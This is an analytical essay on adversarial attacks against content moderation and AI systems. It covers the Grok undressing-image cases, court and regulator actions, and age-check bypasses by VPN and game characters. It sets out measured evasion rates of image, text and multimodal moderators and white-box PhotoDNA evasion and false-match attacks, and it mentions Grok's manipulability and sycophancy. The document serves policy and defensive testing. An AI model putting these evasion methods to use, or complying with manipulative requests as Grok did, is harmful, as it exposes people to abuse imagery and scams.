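Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* quotes a 14 January post in which Musk wrote that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok ("Literally zero") and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that there may be times when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected", in which case "we fix the bug immediately". Musk was describing attacks as an occasional exception, and he didn't say that they accounted for the images already on X.

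### A plain request is hardly an attack

Most accounts of what users did involve no hacking. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that they gave Grok a picture and "simple text prompts". Harrison Dupré (2026) similarly writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that users realised they could just ask.

A request is best called an adversarial attack only when the user disguises or rewords it to get around a refusal. By that standard, many of the early Grok images came from ordinary misuse of a system that did what users asked. The users acted deliberately, and the system produced results that the companies' terms of service forbade. But if that were enough to make a request an attack, the term would cover any forbidden request that a system grants, including one it has no safeguard against.

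A low attack success rate can hide a larger failure to refuse forbidden requests. Suppose 100 people ask an image generator to undress someone in a photograph, and it refuses only 10 of them. Those 10 reword their requests, and one succeeds. The attack success rate is only 10%, but the generator has produced 91 of the 100 forbidden images. Its maker first has to check how often it grants requests that haven't been reworded.

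Some users presumably tried to get around the safeguards xAI added in January, which made the argument about hacking more relevant, but hacking didn't explain every failure. On 9 March, the Dutch foundation Offlimits, which works against online sexual abuse, got Grok to make a sexualised video from a real person's photograph by openly asking for the person to undress.

### Whether manipulation excuses the platform

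Offlimits sued xAI and the companies that run X in February. The companies argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only the tool, and that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI told the court that it should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

The argument that users are responsible has some merit. A user who uploads a photograph may know whether the person in it agreed to the edit, while the software usually can't tell. If providers were in breach every time a user got past their safeguards, nobody could safely offer an image generator, or providers would block so many requests that a swimwear shop could not edit its own catalogue. A user who spends weeks finding an obscure way past a good safeguard also bears more of the blame than one who only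 types a sentence.

A company has a much weaker excuse when it could have foreseen the manipulation. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi comments, Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants*. He also cited "adversarial prompting" when Grok began praising him extravagantly, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. These episodes involved text, but they showed that Grok tended to go along with what users wanted. Anyone adding a tool that edits strangers' photographs should have expected users to exploit that tendency.

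Vergnolle found that X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in one of its annual risk reports under the DSA. In the same report, X concluded that it had the risk under control and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". X may have had good evidence that its controls worked, but after calling the area highly adversarial, it would find it hard to claim surprise when users try to get past them. The DSA requires very large platforms to analyse intentional manipulation, so foreseeable tricks are part of the risk they must assess.

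None of X's three reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle, who examined how the companies and their software fit together, argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The duty to assess also applies before the launch of a feature as risky as Grok's editing feature, so it would not help X much to argue that the feature was new.

### What the Amsterdam court required

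The court ruled for Offlimits on 26 March 2026. The judge found that xAI was the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controlled what Grok could do, and did not decide whether xAI was liable for images that users requested. This usefully separates blame for an image from responsibility for preventing more of them, which arguments about manipulation tend to confuse. A company can have to prevent further images even when a user is to blame for an existing one.

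The case depended largely on whether the January safeguards worked. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent. On 9 March they repeated this and asked Offlimits for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results behind its claims, so the companies could investigate. Offlimits sent examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing. The companies then tried the same prompts and reported that the version of Grok inside X refused them.

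The judge found this insufficient because a refusal on a later attempt didn't show that the safeguards had worked on 9 March, and because the measures apparently didn't cover the standalone app. The companies also said they hadn't tested prompts specifying an underage person, because doing so was illegal. The judge thought this was hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce child abuse images. The law may well have prevented this testing, but a company shouldn't claim to know the result of a test it can't run.

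The judge also saw a contradiction between that claim and the companies' statement that a complete guarantee was impossible. The companies could have said, without contradiction, that Grok refused every request they had tried and that nobody could rule out new tricks.

The order prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which Grok has undressed people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. It also prohibits X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok breaches the ban on undressing. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if, as they claimed, the images were impossible to produce.

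The order makes no exception for a user who defeats a good safeguard. Read literally, it could put xAI in breach because of one very skilled attacker, and no one can guarantee that such an attacker will fail. A court asked to enforce the penalty might read the order less literally. The ruling is also interim, rests on data protection law and Dutch tort law, and doesn't settle what the DSA requires.

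### The investigations in Britain, the EU and the United States

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists X's duties on illegal content and on protecting children from harmful content. When X announced new safeguards that week, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the case open to find out "what went wrong".

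In an update on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content to move faster. It made no findings on the duties to children that it set aside, and it has not yet accused X of a breach. If it finds reasonable grounds, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a service's payments, advertising or access.

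Ofcom's case concerns X as a place where users share content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. If X blocked a request and a user then made the same image in a separate app, Ofcom might have trouble acting against the app, although X would still have duties if the user posted the image on X.

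The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The inquiry therefore covers what X did before the images appeared. It still had no outcome on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the DSA.

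In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the states blame the companies' design choices and avoidance of safeguards. They also allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safety. Oregon's attorney general said that the missing safety measures were "considered a feature, not a bug", as Harrison Dupré reports. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the states can prove them, the companies will gain little by arguing that users manipulated Grok, because a company can't blame users for getting past safeguards that it chose not to build.

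### A finding against Meta on known tactics

The Commission has gone further in a case about scam advertisements. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA on Facebook and Instagram, where millions of such advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) faults Meta for not sufficiently assessing "specific tactics repeatedly used by scammers". One such tactic is AI-generated or altered footage in which public figures appear to have made money from an investment.

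The Commission says that Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged across its first four annual assessments. Meta nonetheless failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted many scam advertisements, often automatically. The Commission wants Meta to use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics, verify advertisers, train its reviewers and exchange warning signs with banks.

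Scammers are as much to blame for their advertisements as Grok's users are for their images, but the Commission doesn't treat this as an excuse for Meta. It expects a platform to learn from tricks that people have already used against it, though it doesn't demand that Meta stop every scam. The finding is preliminary and Meta can still contest it, but it applies the DSA to known manipulation much more clearly than the Temu decision did.

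### Age checks and the children who get around them

The Online Safety Act is more specific about age checks. Services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from encountering it. One common method is age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture or video of their face.

Ofcom's January 2025 guidance sets four criteria for a highly effective age check: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Robustness means that the check works in real conditions as well as in a laboratory. Providers should take steps against circumvention methods that children can easily access and can reasonably be expected to use. The guidance sets no minimum score for accuracy or resistance to attack.

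The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025 under the DSA, also list robustness as a criterion. The Commission does not regard a method as effective if minors can easily circumvent it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms have met their duty to protect minors.

Users quickly showed why the criterion was necessary. In July 2025, when the British duty to protect children took effect, people got past the face scan on the chat service Discord by showing it a video game character. This was a full adversarial attack on the age estimator, and it cost no more than the game. Other people used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a British user appear to be in another country. The website then doesn't run the age check, so a better face model would make no difference.

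Many children can also pass without any trick, because age estimation is imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six age estimation programs. The most accurate had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs. If errors of that size follow a bell curve centred on a person's true age, a website that admits anyone who looks at least 18 would let in about 40% of people who had just turned 17. Raising the required apparent age to 25 would cut that to about 2%, but about 90% of 20-year-olds would fail and need another check, such as an identity document.

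A 17-year-old who passes an age check just by looking into the camera has not defeated a safeguard, and neither has a user who makes a plain request to Grok and gets content it should have blocked. A company that doesn't measure these ordinary failures may blame manipulation for the system's own errors.

Ofcom's published enforcement has often concerned simpler failures than users getting past a safeguard, such as a provider having no safeguard at all. In January 2025 it began a programme on age checks across the adult sector, announced in *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

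The same month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children from encountering pornography. The investigation is not evidence that anyone attacked Pornhub's checks, because a check can also fall short of that duty if it is inaccurate or badly set up.

While investigating Grok, Ofcom found that X users who had not proved they were adults could still open age-gated pornography under specific conditions. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. Testing the face scan alone could have missed the fault, because it was in how X handled accounts that had never passed an age check.

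### Naming circumvention or leaving it to a general duty

Under the rules on age checks, a provider knows in advance that it must consider circumvention, so it can't leave the subject out of its assessment, as X left out Grok. A regulator can also check compliance fairly directly by trying the tricks that children are known to use. If a face scan accepts a video game character, the regulator can show that the check failed without arguing over whether the provider described its systemic risks diligently enough.

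Ofcom's wording also limits what it can expect of providers. They must deal with methods that are easily accessible to children, so a method that requires specialist equipment probably falls outside the criterion. That limit is sensible for age checks, because few children would go to such trouble, but it would be a poor one for scam advertisements, where professional criminals can spend heavily on an attack that earns them more. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, the defender should prepare for more expensive attacks when the attacker's likely gain is larger.

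A general risk duty can cover both kinds of attacker, including people who use tactics that lawmakers never thought of. For example, the Commission could act against Meta over scam advertisements with fake celebrities without first having them added to the DSA. But the platform first decides what belongs in its assessment, and a regulator may need years to show that it decided poorly. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took until December 2026 to reach a preliminary finding.

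It isn't yet clear that an explicit criterion leads to faster enforcement. The September fine is weak evidence, because Ofcom only had to show that the provider had no age checks. A dispute over whether a company had done enough about VPNs or altered faces could take much longer.

The new EU ban on AI systems that digitally undress people gives providers a specific duty and roughly limits how hard it is to meet, since they need only account for circumvention that is foreseeable and technically simple. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, and the DSA already required X to assess the risks of its service. The ban is still useful because it leaves much less room to argue about what was foreseeable.

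## Choosing which attacks to prepare for and testing against them

Platforms cannot test their moderation against every possible attack, so they have to choose which ones to prepare for. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta suggests that they should at least assess the tactics people have already used against them. A fuller threat assessment lists each automated system, who might attack it, what those attackers want, what access they have and what resources an attempt would take.

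### Listing the systems and their likely attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives platforms and their suppliers a shared vocabulary for this work. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system give wrong results (an integrity violation), stop other people from relying on it (an availability breakdown) or extract information from it (a privacy compromise). Evasion violates integrity, while poisoning can violate integrity or availability. Of the two poisoning attacks on the SpamBayes filter, one blocked a competitor's bid and the other made the filter useless for everyone's mail.

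The taxonomy's index has no entry for wrongful removal. Wrongful removal could count as an integrity violation, since the system misjudges a permitted post. But a platform that plans from the index alone may consider only the risk of forbidden content getting through.

Any account holder has two of the capabilities in the taxonomy, because users choose what to upload and can see whether it stays up. If the platform trains its classifier on reports or appeals, users also control a little of the training data. Changing the model or its source code usually takes an insider or a compromised supplier.

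Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack they know it fully, and in a black-box attack they know little or nothing about how it works. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because anyone can carry them out through the ordinary interface. White-box tests are still worthwhile because they show the worst case and because attackers may learn the details of a secret design.

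For a gardening forum that has grown into a large social network, the list might begin like this:

| System | Likely attacker and aim | Access needed | Cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Someone re-uploading a known forbidden picture | An account, and ideally knowledge of the hash function | Seconds or minutes of computing, once the function is known |
| List of forbidden fingerprints | Someone who wants a rival's picture removed everywhere | Permission to edit the list | High for an outsider, low for a dishonest employee |
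| Image and text classifiers | A seller of banned pesticides who wants advertisements to stay up | An account | Almost nothing per post |
| Language model that applies the written policy | The same seller, using prompt injection | An account | Almost nothing per post |
| Automatic restriction after user reports | A grower who wants a competitor's posts hidden | Several accounts | The price of the accounts and an hour's work |
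| Training data from reports and appeals | A group that wants all pesticide advertisements to pass | Many accounts over several weeks | Higher, but the benefit lasts |

Some attacks are easy to overlook when choosing which to prepare for. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes one in which someone alters a forbidden picture before it enters the fingerprint database, so that its fingerprint matches that of a particular innocent picture. The attacker doesn't need to break into the database, because a reviewer completes the attack by correctly adding the forbidden picture. Access controls and backups, which protect the database against tampering, wouldn't help here, but a person who checked the resulting match would see that the pictures differ.

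Cheap attacks deserve attention because many people will try them, but some attackers will spend more. A pesticide seller with a large profit margin, for example, may pay for fifty accounts. The platform also has to weigh the harm, and might reasonably prepare for a rare and expensive attack that spreads child abuse images before a cheap one that spreads insults.

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk anyone should accept, because the answer is "highly contextual". A named senior person at the platform therefore has to decide which risks to accept and record why.

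### When a vendor supplies the classifier

Many platforms buy their moderation software or send posts to a vendor's service, but they keep their legal duties. If a bought classifier misses disguised advertisements for banned pesticides, a very large platform still has to assess and mitigate that risk under the DSA, whatever the vendor owes it under their contract.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard, offers a way to divide the security work. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. The Estonian edition, published by EVS under the same title (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it, which indicates that following the standard brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

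The standard distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy and maintain it. A platform that builds its own classifier is both, as is one that buys a model and retrains it on its own posts, since adapting a model counts as development.

The standard requires both developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Developers must also test a system before releasing it and tell operators about any threats they can't resolve. Operators must check a supplier's security before relying on that supplier. They must also run their own tests before deployment and repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use, so a platform can't meet the standard with a vendor's test results alone.

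Other provisions are only recommendations. Developers "should" share their test findings with operators, for example, and give them early access to new versions. A platform that wants either of these should write it into the contract, along with the right to attack the vendor's system and publish the results.

The standard requires operators to pass information about unresolved threats on to end-users, including consumers who use the system. This suits moderation badly because some of the consumers on a social network are the attackers. A platform could treat its moderators as the classifier's end-users and give the public a more general warning, but the standard contains no explicit exception for this.

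Small platforms often can't negotiate a contract. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) note in *Old Tricks, New Models* that OpenAI's moderation service is free, which makes it attractive to services without their own moderation infrastructure. A small gardening forum can't demand test reports from OpenAI, but it can run a few hundred altered posts through the service and check how it classifies them.

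### What simple alterations did to three image services

The usual measure of evasion, as a formula, is:

attack success rate = flagged posts that pass once altered ÷ all flagged posts tested

Alecci and colleagues applied this formula to Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation in a study of about 600,000 queries. They chose seven alterations that require only ordinary image software and no knowledge of the system under attack: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, greyscale, swapped colour channels and inverted colours.

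To compare the vendors, the researchers drew 1,000 pornographic images at random from a research dataset and sent them to each service unaltered. Amazon flagged 962 of them, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. Only the flagged images went on to the next step. The three alterations that have no adjustable strength gave these rates:

| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
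| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Inverting the colours got about 423 images past Amazon, 62 past Google and 74 past OpenAI. Amazon's weakness is so specific that a customer might remove much of it by also submitting an inverted copy of each upload, which would double the number of queries.

Noise and blur are harder to score because enough of either will defeat any system but also ruin the picture. The researchers therefore set a minimum similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. At a minimum of 0.6, scattering black and white dots over the images succeeded 45.53% of the time against Amazon, 31.68% against Google and 30.37% against OpenAI. In a separate test with no minimum, another kind of noise eventually got every flagged image past OpenAI's service. This result is much less worrying than it sounds because some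 of the images may no longer have been recognisable.

The subject of the image also mattered. In a second dataset, of sexual, violent and self-harm images, inverting the colours got 34.66% of flagged images past OpenAI's service, more than four times the rate for the pornography dataset. Self-harm images were the most likely to get through, averaged across all the alterations. The service had flagged only 704 of the 3,010 unaltered images in these categories. Some of the others may have been harmless images that were mislabelled, but any prohibited images among them got through without an attack.

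The researchers sent images straight to the vendors' services, so these figures don't show how a whole platform performs. A platform may also use hash matching, a second classifier, limits on new accounts, user reports and human reviewers, and it may set different thresholds. The researchers counted an image as flagged if Amazon returned any label or if Google rated a category at least "likely", and other choices would have changed the rates.

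A real platform could also do worse than the rates in the table, because each rate applies to a single alteration, and an attacker can try several on the same picture and use whichever works. The results are most useful as a list of weaknesses to look for, and are only weak evidence about which vendor to choose.

### Attacks on text and on models that read pictures

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested thirteen text moderation systems. They scattered short abusive messages through friendly reviews and used layout and emphasis to help a human reader pick out the abuse. With one attempt per message, detection of hateful messages fell from 98.53% to 4.41% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 86.76% to 11.76% for Microsoft's Azure service and from 77.94% to 1.52% for Perspective. About 92% of the people who saw this kind of text recognised the harmful content.

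Three older attacks, which make small changes to individual words, succeeded much less often. They got past GPT-4o at most 10% of the time and past Perspective about a third of the time. A platform that tested only misspellings could conclude that a modern language model had largely solved the problem.

Part of the new attack's success against Perspective came from a weakness that Gröndahl and colleagues had exploited in 2018 by adding a friendly word. Mixing the abuse into friendly text succeeded about 70% of the time on its own, and the visual emphasis raised this to 99%. The human recognition figures are probably somewhat inflated because participants knew they were looking for harmful content. No live platform took part in the study.

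Multimodal models, which read pictures as well as text, have similar trouble. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,700 pictures containing harmful text that people could read, 1,100 of them collected from the web. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the pictures as safe, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. Both companies have since released newer models, so anyone relying on a current one should repeat the test.

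The models sometimes could not read the text in a picture, and sometimes read it but let the picture through anyway. When the words formed part of a landscape, GPT-5 could read them in only 0.3% of the pictures. In another group, which included messages disguised as ordinary objects such as receipts, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text in 64.2% of the pictures but let through 83.7% of all the pictures in the group. Better text recognition would therefore fix only part of the problem.

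GPT-5's 98.6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 8.11% in the image study. Li and colleagues also call their figure an attack success rate, but they divide by all the pictures in the test, including any whose message the model would have missed even in plain form. Their figure is closer to the share of violations a system misses on a deliberately difficult set. Yang and colleagues likewise count every altered message, but they also report the original detection rates, so readers can see how much the attack changed them. Buyers of moderation software should ask which posts a vendor counted before comparing its attack success rate with a competitor's.

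### Fooling hash matching in both directions

Research on hash matching shows how quickly a threat assessment can go out of date. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reported that PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash had "notable robustness" against black-box evasion. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel worked out a mathematical description that gave the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to change pictures almost invisibly while moving their fingerprints far from the originals'. The attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

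The two results are compatible, because the attackers in the 2024 tests didn't know how the software worked. But a platform that had accepted the risk because PhotoDNA's workings were secret would now need to reconsider. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

Deryck and colleagues also forced false matches, in which an innocent picture gets nearly the same fingerprint as a forbidden one. An attacker could send such a picture to someone to incriminate them. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) had already warned of this danger with NeuralHash and proposed that the platform run a second hash function on its own servers, where attackers can't study it. A forged picture that matches on the first function is then unlikely to match on the second. But requiring both functions to match makes evasion easier, since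 the attacker only has to defeat one of them. A platform can avoid this by sending pictures that match on only one function to a human reviewer.

False matches also happen by accident, and a platform needs to know how often before it can recognise an attack. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found different faces with identical NeuralHash fingerprints after processing about 65,000 photographs. In theory, this should have taken about 280 trillion photographs, so faces are much more likely to share a fingerprint than its length suggests. The result doesn't mean that one upload in 65,000 would trigger a false match, because 65,000 photographs form over two billion pairs.

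A European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. Farid's report doesn't explain how he arrived at it. A platform that relies on a vendor's error rate should ask what the vendor tested and whether the rate applies to each upload or to each comparison with the list.

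Staff can test hash matching without handling illegal images. They can put the fingerprints of harmless pictures on a separate test list, alter the pictures and see which still match. To test for false matches, they can forge different pictures meant to have the same fingerprints as those on the list and see whether any match.

### A loss that overall accuracy hides

Suppose users upload 10 million posts, of which 1%, or 100,000, break the rules. A classifier with 95% recall misses 5,000 of these. If its false positive rate is 0.2%, it also wrongly flags 19,800 of the 9.9 million permitted posts. In total, it misclassifies 24,800 posts, and its accuracy is 99.75%.

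Attackers now alter a fifth of the violating posts, or 20,000. Without the changes, the classifier would have flagged 19,000 of them. With an attack success rate of 30%, 5,700 of those 19,000 get through, and the number of missed posts rises from 5,000 to 10,700. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.75% to 99.70%.

The same calculation works for other numbers:

missed posts = V × (1 − r) + V × a × r × s

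Here V is the number of violating posts, r is recall on unaltered posts, a is the share of violating posts that attackers alter, and s is the attack success rate. The formula assumes that a post the classifier would have missed unaltered still passes after alteration.

Recall falls further, from 95% to 89.3%. Recall on the altered posts alone is 66.5%, but the platform can only calculate that if it can tell which posts people altered. In practice it has to estimate the share from hand-checked samples.

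The formula also helps choose what to fix. Raising ordinary recall from 95% to 96% would prevent 940 misses, while halving the attack success rate to 15% would prevent 2,850. If the second fix also raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, it would flag another 9,900 permitted posts.

### Who should do the testing

An internal red team can see the thresholds and logs, attack the whole pipeline and repeat a test every week. But its members tend to share their colleagues' assumptions, and their managers may want the product to launch on time. The team should therefore report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The European Board for Digital Services' July 2026 report doesn't establish how common such teams are in moderation.

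Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to please the product team, although a testing firm that depends on repeat business may still soften its findings. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Outside testers are most useful before a major launch, if the platform gives them enough access. If they can only submit posts and watch the results, they may spend the whole contract rediscovering what the internal team already knows.

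A bounty programme pays anyone who reports a weakness. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for showing how its photo-cropping algorithm could cause harm. Bounties attract people with unusual ideas, including some who speak languages that the red team doesn't. They can't produce an attack success rate, because participants report only what worked. Every classifier also misses some posts even when nobody is attacking it, so paying for each missed post would soon become too expensive. A platform should instead pay for methods that work repeatedly on a set of test posts.

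Researchers who test platforms without an invitation run a legal risk. A realistic test may require fake accounts and banned content, which usually violate a platform's terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on its political advertisements. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. The policy also may not cover someone who gets an insult past a filter, because it isn't obvious that this counts as finding a security flaw.

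A platform can reduce the risk by promising not to suspend or sue researchers who follow published rules. The rules might require them to hide test posts from other users, limit the number of attempts and report a weakness before publishing it. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, but it doesn't require this promise. The platform gives up little by making the promise, and without it the people most likely to report a weakness responsibly have good reason not to look for one. The promise can't protect researchers from criminal law, so they still can't test with illegal images unless the law provides an exception.

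Researchers disagree about when to tell vendors about weaknesses in their systems. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel notified Apple and Microsoft of their findings, and Apple reproduced all the results that concerned it. Yang and colleagues didn't notify the six vendors they tested before submitting their paper, but promised to do so later. They argued that the weakness was common to all the systems and that no vendor could fix it from a private report. Even if that is true of a full repair, a vendor with some warning could have alerted its customers, who could have sent more oddly formatted posts to reviewers.

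### When to retest and what should stop a release

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Platforms should interpret "major" broadly for moderation systems, because a new threshold or a reworded policy prompt can change which altered posts get through, even if the model stays the same. They can run a short automated test after every such change. A large platform could reasonably run a fuller test every quarter, with an extra round whenever moderators discover a new evasion technique.

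A vendor's customers may not know when its system changes. OpenAI's moderation model is called "omni-moderation-latest", which suggests that the version behind the name can change while the customer's software stays the same. A platform can ask for a fixed version. If it can't get one, it can send the same few hundred test posts every day and investigate when the results change.

Before seeing any test results, the platform should decide which results would block a release, or the launch date will influence the decision. Neither NIST nor ETSI provides a numerical threshold. A sensible rule is to compare the new version with the one already running, because blocking an imperfect update leaves users with the old system, which may be worse.

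Suppose an update to the classifier in the 10-million-post example raises recall on ordinary test data from 95% to 96%, but also raises the attack success rate from 30% to 45%. If attackers still alter a fifth of violating posts, the updated classifier misses 12,640 posts instead of 10,700, so the platform should hold back the update until engineers have fixed the new weakness.

For the most serious content, comparing totals is too lenient. If an easy, repeatable alteration lets known child abuse images through, the platform should stop the release even if the average has improved, unless the current version has the same fault. For rude jokes, it could accept a fairly high attack success rate and fix the problem later.

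The rule also needs a limit on wrongful flags. Li and colleagues trained a small open model on half of their pictures and tested it on the other half. The share that passed fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the false positive rate, which a test of evasion alone would miss, rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. An increase of that size would add about 650,000 wrongful flags on 9.9 million permitted posts.

### How a good result can mislead

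Even the fall to 13.5% probably overstates what the model learned, because its training pictures used the same nine kinds of disguise as the test pictures. Its ability to read the hidden text improved much less, from 24.8% to 34.9%, and Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned to recognise the style of disguised pictures. An attacker using a tenth kind of disguise might succeed nearly as often as before. A platform can check for this by reserving some kinds of attack for tests.

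A fixed set of test attacks loses its value for the same reason. Engineers fix the weaknesses it tests for, so the score improves each quarter while attackers switch to other methods. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning methods have no mathematical proof of security, unlike much of modern cryptography, and that defenders adopt many protections simply because they seem to work. A pass therefore shows only that the system resisted the attacks in the test.

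Small tests are also less precise than they look. If 10 of 100 flagged posts evade detection after being altered, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. With 100 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Even if a red team fails in all 50 of its attempts, the true success rate may not be zero, since a rate of 6% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

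Finally, testing one component can miss faults in the connections between components, like the one Ofcom found in X's age checks. To find these faults, staff can upload altered posts from ordinary-looking accounts, hide the posts from real users, and record whether any part of the system catches them and how long it takes. An attack that fools the classifier achieves little if a reviewer removes the post within ten minutes, but an attack can succeed without fooling the classifier if the flagged post stays visible for three days while it waits in a queue.

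## Human review, user reports and appeals

People and models tend to make different mistakes, which is the main reason to keep people in a moderation system that attackers are trying to fool. The faint changes that made a neural network label images as ostriches don't fool a person. A reviewer who can see the bottle of banned pesticide in an advertisement also won't be fooled by a line of pale text instructing a language model to approve the ad. But a reviewer can check only a few hundred posts a day, so a platform has to choose which few to send for review.

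### Choosing what reviewers see

Platforms usually send the uncertain cases to human reviewers. A gardening network, for example, might remove posts that its classifier scores above 0.8, pass those below 0.4 and send the rest to a person. This is ordinarily a good use of staff, because a classifier makes many of its mistakes on posts near the threshold.

Sending only uncertain scores to human reviewers fails when an attack makes the classifier give wrong scores with high confidence. The altered insults that Hosseini and colleagues submitted to Perspective scored no higher than 20%, so none would have reached a review queue for scores from 40% to 80%. The queue may shrink during such an attack, because some posts that would have received uncertain scores now receive low ones. A manager who judges the situation by the backlog could then mistake the attack for a drop in abusive posts.

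The platform can lower the threshold to catch more. Take the 10 million posts from the testing example as one day's uploads, with 5,700 altered posts getting past a classifier that would otherwise have flagged them. Suppose they all score just below the threshold, and a lower one recovers every one of them but raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.5%. The number of extra posts to review each day is then:

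9,900,000 × 0.3% + 5,700 = 35,400

If each reviewer checks 400 posts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds, the extra posts would require 89 reviewers a day. The platform would need to employ about 125 to allow for two days off a week. Five in six of the extra posts would be permitted. The result would be worse if the attack had pushed the scores down to 0.05, because no workable threshold would then recover the attacked posts, and the new staff would spend their time reviewing permitted ones.

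Platforms can also have people check posts before they spread widely, whatever their score. Suppose 20,000 posts a day are on course for more than 10,000 views. The platform would need 50 reviewers to hold each one back from recommendation until someone has looked at it. A seller could still publish a disguised advertisement but couldn't reach a large audience without getting it past a person, which reduces the gain from evasion.

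The pause is essential. In 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, examined a Meta programme that gave posts by selected prominent users extra human review. The posts stayed up while they waited for that review, on average for more than five days. CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors antisemitism online, still complains of inconsistent enforcement against high-reach accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content. Checking popular posts also does little about harm that needs only a small audience, such as blackmail. The pesticide seller can avoid the check by posting 500 copies that reach 200 people each.

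Attackers can't steer their posts away from a random sample of posts that passed the classifier, because selection doesn't depend on score or popularity. On a normal day, 5,000 violating posts are among the 9.9 million that passed, and a sample of 20,000 would contain about 10 of them. During the attack it would contain about 22. Without an attack, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 days, so the platform would know that something had changed.

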